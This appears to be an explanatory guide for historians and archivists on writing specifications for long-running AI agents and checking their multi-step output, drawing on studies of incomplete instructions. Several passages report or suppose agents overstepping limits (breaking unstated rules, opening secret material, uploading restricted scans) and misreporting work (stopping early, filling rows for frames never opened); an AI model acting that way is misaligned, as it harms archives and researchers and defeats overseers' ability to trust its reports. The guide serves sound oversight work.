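# Specifying goals and checking multi-step AI output in archival and research work

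## What a long AI workflow in an archive or research project looks like

Archivists, historians and other researchers now give AI jobs that run for hours or days, such as searching microfilm for the records of one person or firm, transcribing and indexing handwriting, extracting data from thousands of documents, reviewing a literature, or writing reports with citations. They have to specify each job fully enough that the AI can finish it without further instructions. Afterwards they have to find out whether the result is fit to use, and checking all of it by hand could take as much work as doing the job itself. Both problems are easier to understand with some idea of how these systems run and where their errors arise.

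### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools to reach a goal set by a user. It takes on a whole task, unlike a chatbot, which answers questions one at a time. The historian Mark Humphries describes how agents work in *The Agents Are Waking Up*, in his newsletter Generative History. The agent plans a sequence of steps, acts, looks at the results, revises its approach and acts again until it determines that the task is done, then reports back. A run can last for hours and cost hundreds of dollars. Agents tend to stop too early on long tasks.

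Suppose the task is to save every document that mentions a certain ship from one reel of microfilm. The agent plans to open the frames in order. It finds an index in the first few, so it changes the plan and goes straight to the frames the index lists. One of them is illegible at normal size, so the agent enlarges the image and reads it again. Every result is added to the text the model uses to choose its next action. A wrong inference near the start, such as that the index is complete, can therefore affect every later step.

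A model alone only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it files, tools and memory and runs its loop of actions. For example, when the model writes a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and returns the contents to the model. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness for programmers. Anthropic's Claude Cowork is a harness for general office and research work. It gives a model supervised access to a folder on the user's computer, a web browser and a protected space for running code.

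Archivists have their own terms for the work that agents are starting to do. Description means recording who created a body of records, when, what it concerns and how it is arranged. It produces a finding aid, a guide to what a collection holds and where to find it, by box or reel. Appraisal means deciding which records have enough lasting value to keep. In a sensitivity review, staff read records before release to find anything that law or policy requires them to withhold, such as medical details of living people.

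### Two projects by one historian

Humphries gives two examples of his own in *Where Do Stochastic Parrots Go When They Die?*, also in Generative History. In one, he had Claude Cowork search a few dozen online microfilms of around 1,000 pages each for a handful of relevant documents. The agent ran continuously for most of a week, largely because Cowork handles one task at a time. Humphries thinks the search would have taken him many weeks, and that dozens of agents working in parallel could have done it in minutes. He calls the result excellent but doesn't report how many relevant documents the agent missed, a figure another historian would want when there are so few to find.

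His other example, a study of vaudeville with his colleague David Monod, shows a whole workflow, meaning all the steps from source material to finished output, whether people or software perform them. The two began with about 600 issues of the trade magazine *Variety* (some 15,000 pages) and about 9,000 pages of theatre managers' reports. They used a program called ArchivePearl to transcribe the pages, then extracted every review of an act between 1905 and 1925 into a database of about 150,000 records. Google's Gemini 3 model extracted details from each record, including the date, the theatre, the sights and sounds of the act, and the audience's reaction. All this took a few days, whereas Monod and a team of graduate assistants had spent several years on a 10% sample of the same material in an earlier project.

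Humphries and Monod used an agent only in the final stage. They gave Google's Antigravity Agent the database, data analysis software and a file that explained the project, the field names and how they had extracted the data, then asked it questions. For a chart of dance acts by year, the agent wrote code to count the matching records and draw the chart. Humphries stresses that an ordinary chatbot has to do such sums "in its head" and usually gets them badly wrong. He concludes that the chart is accurate to the dataset, which seems right. But a transcription program and a model produced that dataset, and he reports no error rate for them. The agent also chose which synonyms of "dancers" to count. A misread review or an act in the wrong category could therefore make the chart wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

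### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report on METR's November 2026 results, which says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The tasks have to be much shorter if the user wants reliable results. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file from October 2026, gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 17.4 hours, and an 80% chance on tasks that take about 3.1 hours. Across six models, the task length at 80% is roughly a tenth to a quarter of the length at 50%.

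These lengths describe how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI runs, so Humphries's week of continuous searching does not count as a week-long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly says that searching ten million words for a few items is not a long task in its sense, because many workers could divide the text between them. A long task has parts that depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault. METR's tasks are also mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and few archival jobs come in that form.

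### An invented job

The calculations from here on use a hypothetical job. A historian has 40 reels of microfilm with 1,000 pages each, or 40,000 pages in total. An agent has to find every document about one trading family, transcribe it, extract its date, its place and the people it names, and write a report with citations on what the documents show.

A person who spent one minute on each of the film's 40,000 pages would need 667 hours, or nearly seventeen 40-hour weeks, to look through it once. An agent that finished the reading in six days, running continuously, would spend about 13 seconds a page. METR would not call the search a long task, because it consists of 40,000 short ones. The report is much closer to a long task, since a sentence on page ten may depend on how the agent identified a cousin on page two.

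The job looks like one request but asks for four kinds of output, and they go wrong in different ways.

The selection is the set of documents that the agent picks out of the film. It can include documents that don't belong, such as those about an unrelated family with the same surname, and the historian will notice these when reading them. It can also lack documents that do belong. If a letter is missing, the historian can't tell from the selection whether the agent overlooked it or the reel had nothing relevant on it.

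The transcribed text can contain both misreadings and inventions. Computational History's *Reading for Structure* describes a trial on the handwritten guest register of a plantation near Savannah, Georgia, which visitors signed between 1933 and 1935. On the first attempt, without detailed instructions, the model produced names that were not on the page and ran separate entries together. An invented name can look as plausible as a real one, but anyone with the patience can check the text against the page image.

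An entry in the data table can be wrong even when every word of the transcription is right. The agent may enter the day a clerk received a letter as the day the merchant wrote it, or turn a father and son who share a name into one person. Skimming the date column will not reveal the wrong date, because it looks plausible.

The report is an argument, and its typical faults are mismatches between its claims and their sources. A footnote can cite a real document that supports only a weaker claim or doesn't address the claim at all. The report can also represent every cited document accurately and still be wrong about the family, if the search missed letters that would have changed its conclusions.

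### How errors accumulate

Each of these outputs rests on the one before it. For a single document to come out right at the end, the agent has to find it, transcribe it, enter it in the table and represent it fairly in the report. Suppose that each of the four steps goes right 95% of the time, and that the steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The share of documents that come through all four is then

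0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

If each step is 95% accurate, then of 1,000 documents on the family, 950 are still right after the search, about 903 after the transcription, 857 after the data entry and 815 after the report. Nearly one in five is wrong somewhere, although no single step looks bad. When each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the share of documents that are right at the end is *p* to the power *n*. Metavert gives 36% for a chain of twenty steps at 95%. To have 95% of documents right after four steps, the agent needs to be about 98.7% accurate at each one, and after twenty steps about 99.7%.

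The 81% figure is useful for planning but easy to take too literally. Multiplying the rates is exact if each 95% is the success rate on the documents that all earlier steps got right. A project that tests each step separately, on a separate sample, doesn't have that number, because errors may share a cause. A water-stained letter is hard to spot, read and date, so it may well fail at every step. If the same 5% of documents fail at every step, 95% come out right, but if no document fails more than once, the failures add up to 20% and only 80% come out right. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 80% to 95%, and 81% is near the bottom of that range.

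When errors share a cause, the total may be better but the damage to the history worse. These errors cluster in one clerk's handwriting, on one badly filmed reel or around one spelling of the surname. If one customs house spelled the name differently and the agent never searched for that spelling, the report will miss all of the family's trade through that port, while average accuracy across the 40 reels stays respectable. METR found similar clustering in software tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a job again may help with the mixed cases, but many of the failures would remain.

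The simple sum also leaves out later corrections, which do fix some earlier mistakes in practice. If a transcription dates a letter to 1738 but the letters on either side are from 1788, the agent on its next pass, or a human reviewer, can go back to the image. A check that found and corrected half of the faulty documents would raise the 81% to about 91%. But it would also have to find missing documents, and later correction is weakest there because a transcriber can't correct a letter that the search never delivered.

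### Work that a test can judge and work that only an expert can

A computer could catch some of these errors, but others need a historian. In Generative History, Humphries distinguishes between what he calls deterministic and non-deterministic work. Computer code mostly either runs or doesn't, and developers can use that result to train better models. In most knowledge work, there may be no single correct answer, or only an expert can tell whether an answer is correct. Humphries expects agents to get good at this work anyway, though he offers this as an intuition. He points to mathematics, where models have made progress even though a new proof of an unsolved problem, which is either valid or invalid, still needs an expert to check it. He thinks many ordinary office and research tasks will be easier to grade than such proofs.

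Results from late 2026 still show the gap. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the research institute Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% reliability agents manage real tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI (the OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment). He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to score them.

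None of this is archival work, and a testable task can still be hard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing one kind of specialised code.

A self-described university leader replied to Humphries with a different account of which tasks agents can take over. The reader argued that agents have taken over tasks such as legal document review, customer support triage and online student assignments, which institutions had already spent years turning into templates, often to make them easier to manage or grade. Situated judgement, institutional memory and knowledge that people have but can't spell out are, in the reader's view, harder for agents to take over.

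On that view, agents should take over filling in the standard fields of archival descriptions well before they take over appraisal. In the invented job, the date and place columns are already close to a template. A historian has to judge whether a letter "concerns" the family if it discusses their ship but never names them. But if the historian decides this in advance and writes down the rule, along with what to enter when a date is illegible, a test can check that part of the work instead of an expert.

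## What goes wrong when the instructions are incomplete

If the historian doesn't write down whether a letter about the family's ship counts, the agent will probably decide for itself, and the historian may never learn that there was a decision to make. In 2026 several research groups measured the effect of such gaps by taking tasks with complete instructions, removing part of the information or making it vaguer, and comparing the results.

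Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first examined what researchers leave out of their questions. For two weeks they collected three junior researchers' conversations with an agent that searches the literature and writes reports with citations. They then compared each first question with the researcher's revised version after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the revised version contained new information. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked the scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as its format. The sample was small, with three researchers in engineering and computer science, but a historian could easily leave out the same kinds of information, such as the years to cover or the archive's own name for a type of record.

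Wen and colleagues then removed such details from existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents. Reports based on the incomplete questions met the original need less well, but the cited documents supported the claims about as often as before for the two agents whose citations they checked. The agents' searches relied less on the user's question and more on what the models had learned in training. In the microfilm job, an agent that didn't know the period could write a well-sourced report on the wrong decades, and checking the footnotes would not expose the mistake.

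### Goal, context and constraint gaps

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different kinds of missing information. They divided the instructions for 48 computer tasks into three parts. The goal is the result the user wants and what counts as finished. The context is what the agent needs to know to produce the result, such as which files to use and how to submit it. The constraints are the rules on what the agent may open, change or do without approval.

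Each task had one complete version and six degraded ones, in which one of the three parts was either ambiguous (open to several reasonable readings) or missing. Huang and colleagues ran every version three times with each pairing of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored each run on completion (whether the agent produced the required output and carried out the required steps) and compliance (whether it followed all the rules in the complete version, including any it had not been shown). A run counted as a success only if it passed both checks. They also counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that users commonly pay for.

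| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
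| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

Unclear goals reduced completion the most, by an average of 57.2 percentage points across the ambiguous and missing versions. Part of the drop came from agents that stopped to ask what the user wanted and got no answer. In the microfilm job, the historian might tell the agent to "go through the reels for the family" without saying whether to produce page images, a table or a report. The agent might then return a two-page description of the reels. That wastes a run, but the historian can see at once that the output is wrong.

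Unclear context cut completion almost as much, by 51.3 points, and increased token use the most. The agents used 66,600 more tokens per run than with complete instructions, an increase of 62%. Huang and colleagues think the agents may have used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources. The historian's folder might hold both the original scans and a set of low-resolution copies. If the instructions don't specify which to use, the agent may spend hours comparing them or read all 40 reels from the low-resolution copies.

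When constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0 points. When the rules were missing altogether, the agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule.

### Work that looks finished

A constraint gap is the most dangerous of the three because it doesn't show in the output. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek's V4 Pro model wrote a report on a website's access logs twelve times, in two harnesses, with either complete instructions or ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, but five of the runs failed the compliance check, including one in which the agent had opened secret material.

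Suppose the archive lets the historian read its scans but forbids uploading them to outside services, and the historian forgets to tell the agent. The agent sends the faded pages to an online transcription service and gets good text back. The historian could correct a wrong date afterwards, but can't undo this upload. The selection, the table and the report all look as they should, and the only evidence of the upload is in the trace, the record of the agent's actions.

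*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that run commands and change software systems. Harmless but incomplete instructions led agents to act on the wrong target or go beyond what the user intended.

The 0% success rate with missing constraints probably exaggerates the danger. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete instructions forbade the agent to open a private profile and a validation packet. For the missing-constraint version, Huang and colleagues removed the ban and the warnings in the tool descriptions, and also told the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". An agent that used it failed. The ambiguous version is a fairer guide because it kept a ban on clearly secret material, although its tool descriptions also made the restricted material sound relevant. Compliance in that version was 46.6%.

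The tasks are also very different from archival work. They include counting the lines in a file and setting directory permissions, and each run had a limit of 300 seconds. A six-day microfilm search is more than 1,700 times as long, which gives an agent more time to work out which scans to use but also more chances to break a rule it doesn't know. The exact percentages therefore won't carry over. The pattern seems more likely to, because an agent that doesn't know a rule has no reason to follow it, however long the job is.

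Choosing a stronger model may not help much. With complete instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average success rate of the five models, at about 84%, but it came fourth on the degraded versions, at 17.0%.

### Which missing details matter

Some omissions are harmless. For example, an agent that doesn't know the file format of the scans can look in the folder. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested which details matter by running tasks without them. They sorted the details into four dimensions: the goal (what to produce), the constraints (thresholds, selection criteria and methods), the input (where the data comes from) and the context (the background knowledge the agent needs to interpret the request).

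The two studies therefore use "constraint" differently. Pu and colleagues would count a rule that only letters from 1780 to 1800 qualify, whereas Huang and colleagues reserve the word for permissions and prohibitions. The method of work is also a constraint in Pu and colleagues' sense. In *Bottlenecks, Side Quests, and the Calculus of Historical Research*, a historian describes telling Claude Code to extract the data from a folder of scanned historical tables. Claude Code kept trying a traditional character-recognition program, but the historian had in mind a model that can use the layout of a page to interpret a misprinted place name. The historian then switched to Gemini, so it is unclear whether naming the method would have been enough.

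To test a detail, Pu and colleagues removed it and ran the task several times. If every run failed, they classed the detail as critical. If some runs succeeded but the outcomes varied, the agent was guessing, and they called the task divergent. If every run succeeded in the same way, the agent could infer the detail, and they called the omission benign. They set aside cases where all the runs reached the same "wrong" result because the shortened instructions described a different but valid task. For example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users when the ages are removed. Similarly, the request for the family's letters from 1780 to 1800 becomes a clear request for all the family's letters when the dates are removed.

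A historian could try this on one reel whose relevant pages are already known. At 13 seconds a page, three runs over 1,000 pages would take about eleven hours. If the three runs selected different sets of pages, that would suggest the instructions are incomplete, although agents' selections can vary even with complete instructions.

On tasks that required agents to choose and use software tools, five models averaged a 96% success rate with complete instructions, about 51% with one detail removed, and 39% with two removed. When the agents had a tool for asking a simulated user questions, the rates with missing details rose to about 71% and 73%. Asking recovered more when two details were missing because the user had more to supply. The recovery was much smaller on office tasks in a simulated company, where removing details lowered the success rate from 66% to 30% and asking questions raised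 it to only 37%.

These success rates count a task as a success if at least one of three runs succeeded, so a historian who runs a job once should expect a lower one. They also don't show how often a forgotten detail matters in ordinary use, because Pu and colleagues deliberately left a critical detail out of half the variants in the tool-use set.

### Missing or merely vague

Huang and colleagues found that missing information did more harm than ambiguous information for goals, context and constraints alike. Pu and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. At least one of three runs succeeded in 29.6% of cases when they deleted details from the office tasks, but in only 19.2% when they replaced the same details with vague wording. In one task, they replaced the exact colour code for a spreadsheet heading with "a specific shade of blue". They suggest that vague wording leads agents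 to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a missing detail may prompt them to ask a question.

Part of the difference comes from how much information each study removed. The exact colour code is lost whether the phrase is vague or absent, but in AM-Bench an ambiguous instruction usually keeps more information than a missing one. For example, the ambiguous version of the scheduling task still banned clearly secret material, while the missing version had no ban.

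The other difference is whether anyone answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues' agents got no answers, so an agent that noticed a gap and stopped to ask could leave the task unfinished and fail. Agents asked in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal but in only 13.2% with an ambiguous one. Huang and colleagues estimate that with answers, success would have been 36.6% with a missing goal and 31.6% with an ambiguous one, reversing their original result that a missing goal was worse. For context and constraints, missing information was still worse than ambiguous information.

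So the estimate supports Pu and colleagues' explanation for goals, but their evidence for it is limited. They compared deleted and vague details using only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and don't report how many questions it asked. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a later study by Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), the same model asked no questions in 100 sessions on tasks from the same simulated company.

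A historian who hasn't settled the dates should probably say so in the instructions and be available to answer questions, because an agent told to search "the relevant period" may choose its own dates. This only works if the agent asks; otherwise it may search every decade on the film.

### When a question is worth its cost

Every question interrupts someone, and the agent may have to wait for the answer. Too many questions also make people trust the agent less. If the microfilm agent were unsure about 1% of the 40,000 pages and asked about each one, the historian would have 400 questions to answer, or more than 13 hours' work at two minutes each. But asking once whether to include letters that mention only the ship could settle many of them.

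Pu and colleagues made asking questions seem more or less of a burden by varying what they told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 about its user. When told that the user was waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions added only about nine points. Choosing better questions can also reduce the number needed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model for software tasks that was trained to ask relevant questions that the user could answer. It matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

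Gulati and colleagues studied how the timing of an answer affects its value by supplying the missing information at set points in a run. They reasoned that an answer can be worth at most its value at the start, multiplied by the share of the work that doesn't yet depend on a guess. In one set of tool tasks, an answer about the goal after 10% of the run raised success from 40% to 78%, almost as high as with complete instructions. After 30% of the run, the same answer raised success only to 50%, and after 70% it no longer helped. Answers about inputs were worth less at the start but lost value more slowly.

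They also claim that any answer after the midpoint of the run is worse than none, but in their own software repair tasks, an answer about constraints after 90% of the run still gave 68% success, against 56% with no answer.

For a six-day search, the first 10% is about 14 hours. An agent should ask any questions about the goal on the first day, preferably before it opens a reel. In Gulati and colleagues' trials, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average 50% of the way through. On the microfilm job, that would be about the third day. The historian could still have the agent reread the earlier reels, but would pay for the reading twice. These are older models, and newer ones may ask at better times.

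### Why questions leave most violations in place

Agents in AM-Bench rarely asked about constraints, doing so in 5.8% of runs with ambiguous constraints and 4.9% of runs with missing ones. A missing rule doesn't have to stop an agent from working, the way a missing goal might. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure in a simulated science laboratory. After researchers removed the rule for matching results to boxes, some agents chose the wrong box when they could have asked for the rule.

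To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. Where constraints were missing, that average was 64.8% success for the runs with questions. Since only 4.9% of runs had any, overall success would rise from zero to

0.049 × 0.648 ≈ 0.032,

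or 3.2%. Compliance across the ambiguous and missing constraint versions would rise only from about 26% to 30.1%. Even this is generous, because the calculation assumes a complete answer and ignores any rule the agent broke before it asked.

Pu and colleagues' results look much more hopeful. On the tool tasks, asking questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate with missing constraints from 36.7% to 77.5%. But those constraints were mostly details of the work, such as thresholds and date ranges, and the instructions warned the agents that information might be missing and told them to ask for it. If a historian added the same warning, an agent might well ask about the dates. It would be less likely to ask whether it may upload scans, since an agent that can already upload them has no obvious reason to ask. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state the constraints first, then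 the goal and then the context, though they haven't tested that order.

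## Writing the specification, part by part

A specification is the written statement of the goal, context, constraints, outputs and stopping rule that an agent gets before it starts. Ferrara (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI*, suggests testing whether the researcher would hand the instructions to a new research assistant without further explanation. If not, they aren't finished. If the researcher can't write a definition that an assistant could apply, the task isn't ready for a model either.

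The test is slightly too easy, because a human assistant who was unsure would probably ask, whereas agents often guess. An agent therefore needs everything the assistant needs, plus a rule for what to do when it is unsure.

The parts below are in the order a person would probably think of them, with the purpose first and the permissions much later. Huang and colleagues advise putting the constraints first, and anyone who wants to do that can move them to the top afterwards.

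### Ferrara's prompt for finding lynchings

Ferrara, an economic historian, gives an annotated example of a first prompt to an agent that has to find reports of lynchings in a large newspaper collection.

| Part | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Task | Extract information on lynchings from 2 million newspaper pages, 1860 to 1900 |
| Data | Text files in a named folder, possibly with transcription errors |
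| Output | One spreadsheet file, with columns for the date and location of the lynching, the newspaper, the page number and the source file |
| Definition | "An extra-legal mob killing of a person"; opinion pieces, court reports and legislative debates don't count |
| Period vocabulary | Mob justice, mob violence, summary execution and similar phrases |
| Examples | Two files that describe a lynching and two that don't |

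The vocabulary is needed because a search for "lynching" alone would miss many cases. The software that transcribed the page images often misspelled words, and newspapers rarely used "lynching" for mob killings before the 1880s. Ferrara therefore tells the agent to look for the event, not the word. He also suggests asking a model for period terms, but warns that the list may be incomplete and that the researcher has to check it.

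He advises writing the definition first, then adding examples for cases it leaves unclear. Examples that are too alike can narrow what the model accepts, and examples that contradict the definition can make the results worse. When a test exposes a problem, he would revise the definition before the examples.

An assistant would still have questions about this prompt. If ten newspapers report the same lynching, the agent will presumably enter ten rows. That is right for a study of press coverage but would badly inflate a count of victims, and the prompt doesn't specify which kind of study this is. It also has no rule for an article that dates the killing only to "last Tuesday night". Ferrara recommends an "uncertain" option elsewhere in the guide but leaves it out here.

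### Purpose, scope and definitions

In the invented microfilm job, the family is the Pascoes of Falmouth, who traded between 1780 and 1800 and owned a ship named the *Marigold*. An unrelated Pascoe family lived in Truro.

A specification starts with the purpose and use of the output, because they determine which mistakes matter. Instead of "Find everything about the Pascoes," a researcher could write "Find out whom the Pascoes traded with, for a journal article. A missed letter is worse than an irrelevant one." This gives the agent a reason to keep a customs entry that lists only the *Marigold*'s cargo. Without the second sentence, it might drop doubtful documents to keep the selection tidy.

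Adjectives in a specification need care. In a post about harnesses for long-running work, an Anthropic engineer describes adding the phrase "museum quality" to the criteria for website designs, after which the designs began to look alike. Similarly, a historian who asks for a "compelling" account of the family may get more drama than the letters support.

The next part of the specification covers scope and sources. "Use the microfilm" lets the agent skip frames or work from the wrong copies. A better instruction is "Open every frame of reels 1 to 40 in the folder of original scans. Don't use the reel indexes to skip frames, and don't add facts from websites or from memory." The last part guards against the agent relying on its training, as Wen and colleagues observed.

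The definition determines which documents are selected. "Save the relevant documents" doesn't say what "relevant" means. One of Ferrara's examples of a bad prompt has the same fault, asking a model to judge whether an article is relevant to lynching without defining the term. For the Pascoes, a usable definition would be: "Include any document from 1780 to 1800 that names a Falmouth Pascoe, their firm or the *Marigold*. Exclude the Truro family." Under this definition, letters from those years that mention only the ship are included.

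Period vocabulary for this job includes the spellings Pasco and Paskoe, phrases such as "the house at Falmouth" for the firm, and the abbreviations in merchants' dates. In a letter of 3 May, "the 28th ult." means 28 April and "the 2nd inst." means 2 May. An agent that misreads these abbreviations could put an event in the wrong month.

### Output format and rules of evidence

"Put the results in a spreadsheet" doesn't define a row. One agent might enter a letter and its three enclosures as one row, and another as four. A better instruction is "One row per document, counting each enclosure separately. Give the date written and the date received in separate columns, as year-month-day." Anthropic's *Define outcomes* recommends criteria of this kind because a grader can apply them. It contrasts "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" (a CSV is a plain-text spreadsheet file) with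 "The data looks good." For users who have no criteria yet, it suggests giving the model a good finished example and asking what makes it good.

Some format rules are too important to leave to the prompt. Pirmoradi, Momeni and colleagues (2026), in *Scriptorium*, describe a library search system with seven AI agents. They use the prompt for rules that affect only a human reader, such as the length of a summary, but enforce a rule in code when breaking it would also break the next piece of software. For example, the system cuts suggested search queries to seven words because it displays them as buttons. In the microfilm job, a short program could reject any row without a reel and frame number.

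The rules of evidence prevent the agent from filling gaps with plausible text. "Be accurate and cite your sources" is too general to change the agent's behavior much. The historian could write: "Give the reel and frame for every transcription, table entry and claim. Keep the original spelling. Mark words you can't read as illegible. If a letter has no date, enter 'not stated', and put any date you infer in a separate column with your reason." Similarly, Pirmoradi and colleagues require their agent for research methods to report a missing detail as not stated, and their citation agent marks missing fields.

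A report needs further rules, because its claims can have different degrees of support. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to the company's harness for programmers, gives the example of a user who wanted an agent to reproduce the results of a finance paper on hedging. The weak instruction was to reproduce the paper. The stronger one was to write a report that separated what the agent had reproduced, what it had only approximated, what it couldn't attempt and what remained uncertain. The agent rebuilt much of the work, but the original random seeds and training data were unavailable, so it reported a partial and approximate reproduction. The historian could likewise ask the agent to separate what a document states, what the agent inferred and what can't be determined from the film.

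### Permissions and doubts

Listing the permitted actions prevents damage that wouldn't show in the output. "Respect the archive's rules" is useless if the agent hasn't seen the rules. A better instruction is "Read the scans folder. Write only to the results folder. Don't send images or text to any other service."

But before writing this, the historian needs to settle whether the archive's terms allow the agent to read the pages. An agent that runs on a company's servers sends the pages to that company as it reads them. Ferrara argues that sending them already discloses them to a third party, whatever the company does with the data later, and that a cautious researcher with an agreement against disclosure should not use such a service. If the archive forbids uploads, the historian needs either its permission to use the agent or a model that runs on a computer the historian controls. Ferrara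 adds that locally run models are noticeably worse at reading handwriting.

A written ban also works only if the agent follows it. It is safer to make the forbidden action impossible, for example by giving the agent a read-only copy of the scans and blocking other websites. Scriptorium's summarising agent receives only the documents a user has attached, so it can't draw on the rest of the collection. Ferrara recommends restricting agents to the project folder and keeping the original data somewhere else.

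The next part is an "uncertain" option. If the agent can only answer "yes" or "no", it has to label a damaged page that mentions "Mr Pascoe" but no town, and that label will look as confident as all the others. Ferrara warns that the researcher then can't tell which cases the model handled well and which it handled badly.

Adding "Tell me how sure you are, from one to five" is a weak fix, because Ferrara reports that models can't assess their own uncertainty accurately when asked for such a score. (Scriptorium's routing model still uses one, asking the user to clarify a request when it rates its confidence below 0.7, but Pirmoradi and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with users.) It's better to give the model a condition that someone can check on the page, such as "If the page doesn't show which Pascoe family it means, mark it 'uncertain' and give the reason in one sentence." The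 reasons also let the historian sort a long list of uncertain pages by cause.

Most doubts can wait on that list, but some affect the whole job. The instruction "Ask if anything is unclear" may produce hundreds of questions or none. The historian could instead write "Stop and ask if a reel won't open, or if a type of document that the definition doesn't cover appears on more than ten pages. Put all other doubts on the list and carry on." OpenAI also asks users to specify what the agent should report when it is blocked, including what it tried, what it found and what it needs next.

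### What counts as finished

Vague instructions make it easier for an agent to stop too early. An agent told to "Continue until you've searched everything" has to judge for itself whether it has done so. A better stopping condition is "You are finished when the page list has 40,000 rows, each with a status, and every selected document has a transcription and a row in the table. Count the rows with a program and print the totals."

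OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code now let a user set a goal, and the agent keeps starting new rounds of work until it has met that goal. OpenAI recommends six parts for a goal: the outcome, the evidence that will prove it, what must not get worse along the way, what the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when to give up and report. It also warns that running out of budget doesn't count as finishing. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* recommends one measurable end state, a stated way to check it, and any constraints that matter.

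In Claude Code, a second model judges after each round whether the agent has met the condition. This evaluator reads only the conversation and does not open files, so if the agent says it has read all 40 reels, the evaluator has only that statement to judge by. The repaired wording therefore makes the agent print the totals. A total of 40,000 rows shows that the list is complete, but the agent could have filled in rows for frames it never opened.

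*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) describes an Anthropic system with more thorough checks. One agent writes a research brief with citations, and a separate grader opens every web address and checks every quotation. The first agent revises the brief until it passes.

Neither laboratory's list of parts includes definitions of what to look for. Their examples mostly come from programming, where the tests already contain those definitions. Historians have no such tests, so they should expect to spend much of their effort on definitions. The advice also comes from the companies themselves, and they give no figures for how much a well-written goal improves results.

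### Steps that leave a file behind

A long job is easier to check if each step ends with a file that a person can open. The microfilm job divides into five such steps.

| Step | File | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A list of all frames, each marked yes, no, uncertain or unreadable | Whether any frame is missing, and what the agent rejected |
| Transcription | One text file per document, with reel and frame | The text against the image |
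| Data entry | A table with one row per document | Dates, places and names against the transcription |
| Argument | A list of claims with the documents that support each | Whether the evidence supports the claim |
| Writing | The report | Whether it contains claims that aren't on the list |

If the agent delivered only the report, a wrong date could come from a misread numeral, a mistake in the table or a careless sentence, and the historian would have to reconstruct the work to find out which. With the files, the historian can trace the error in a few minutes.

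The first three steps can also run reel by reel. At 13 seconds a frame, the agent needs about 3.6 hours to read a reel. If it starts marking every blank page as unreadable, the historian can notice after one reel rather than after six days.

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a similar arrangement for programming. A plan file lists the milestones, and the agent has to run its checks after each one and fix any failures before continuing. In Anthropic's harness, the agent that built the software and the agent that tested it agreed in writing on what "done" meant before each stage, using 27 criteria for one of them.

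The Anthropic engineer later removed these stages because the newer Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a long job coherent without them. The harness then checked the work once, at the end. Some current advice about small steps may become outdated in the same way, because it is meant to keep the agent on track. But people will need intermediate files for as long as they have to check the work, however capable the agent is.

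### How instructions survive a long run

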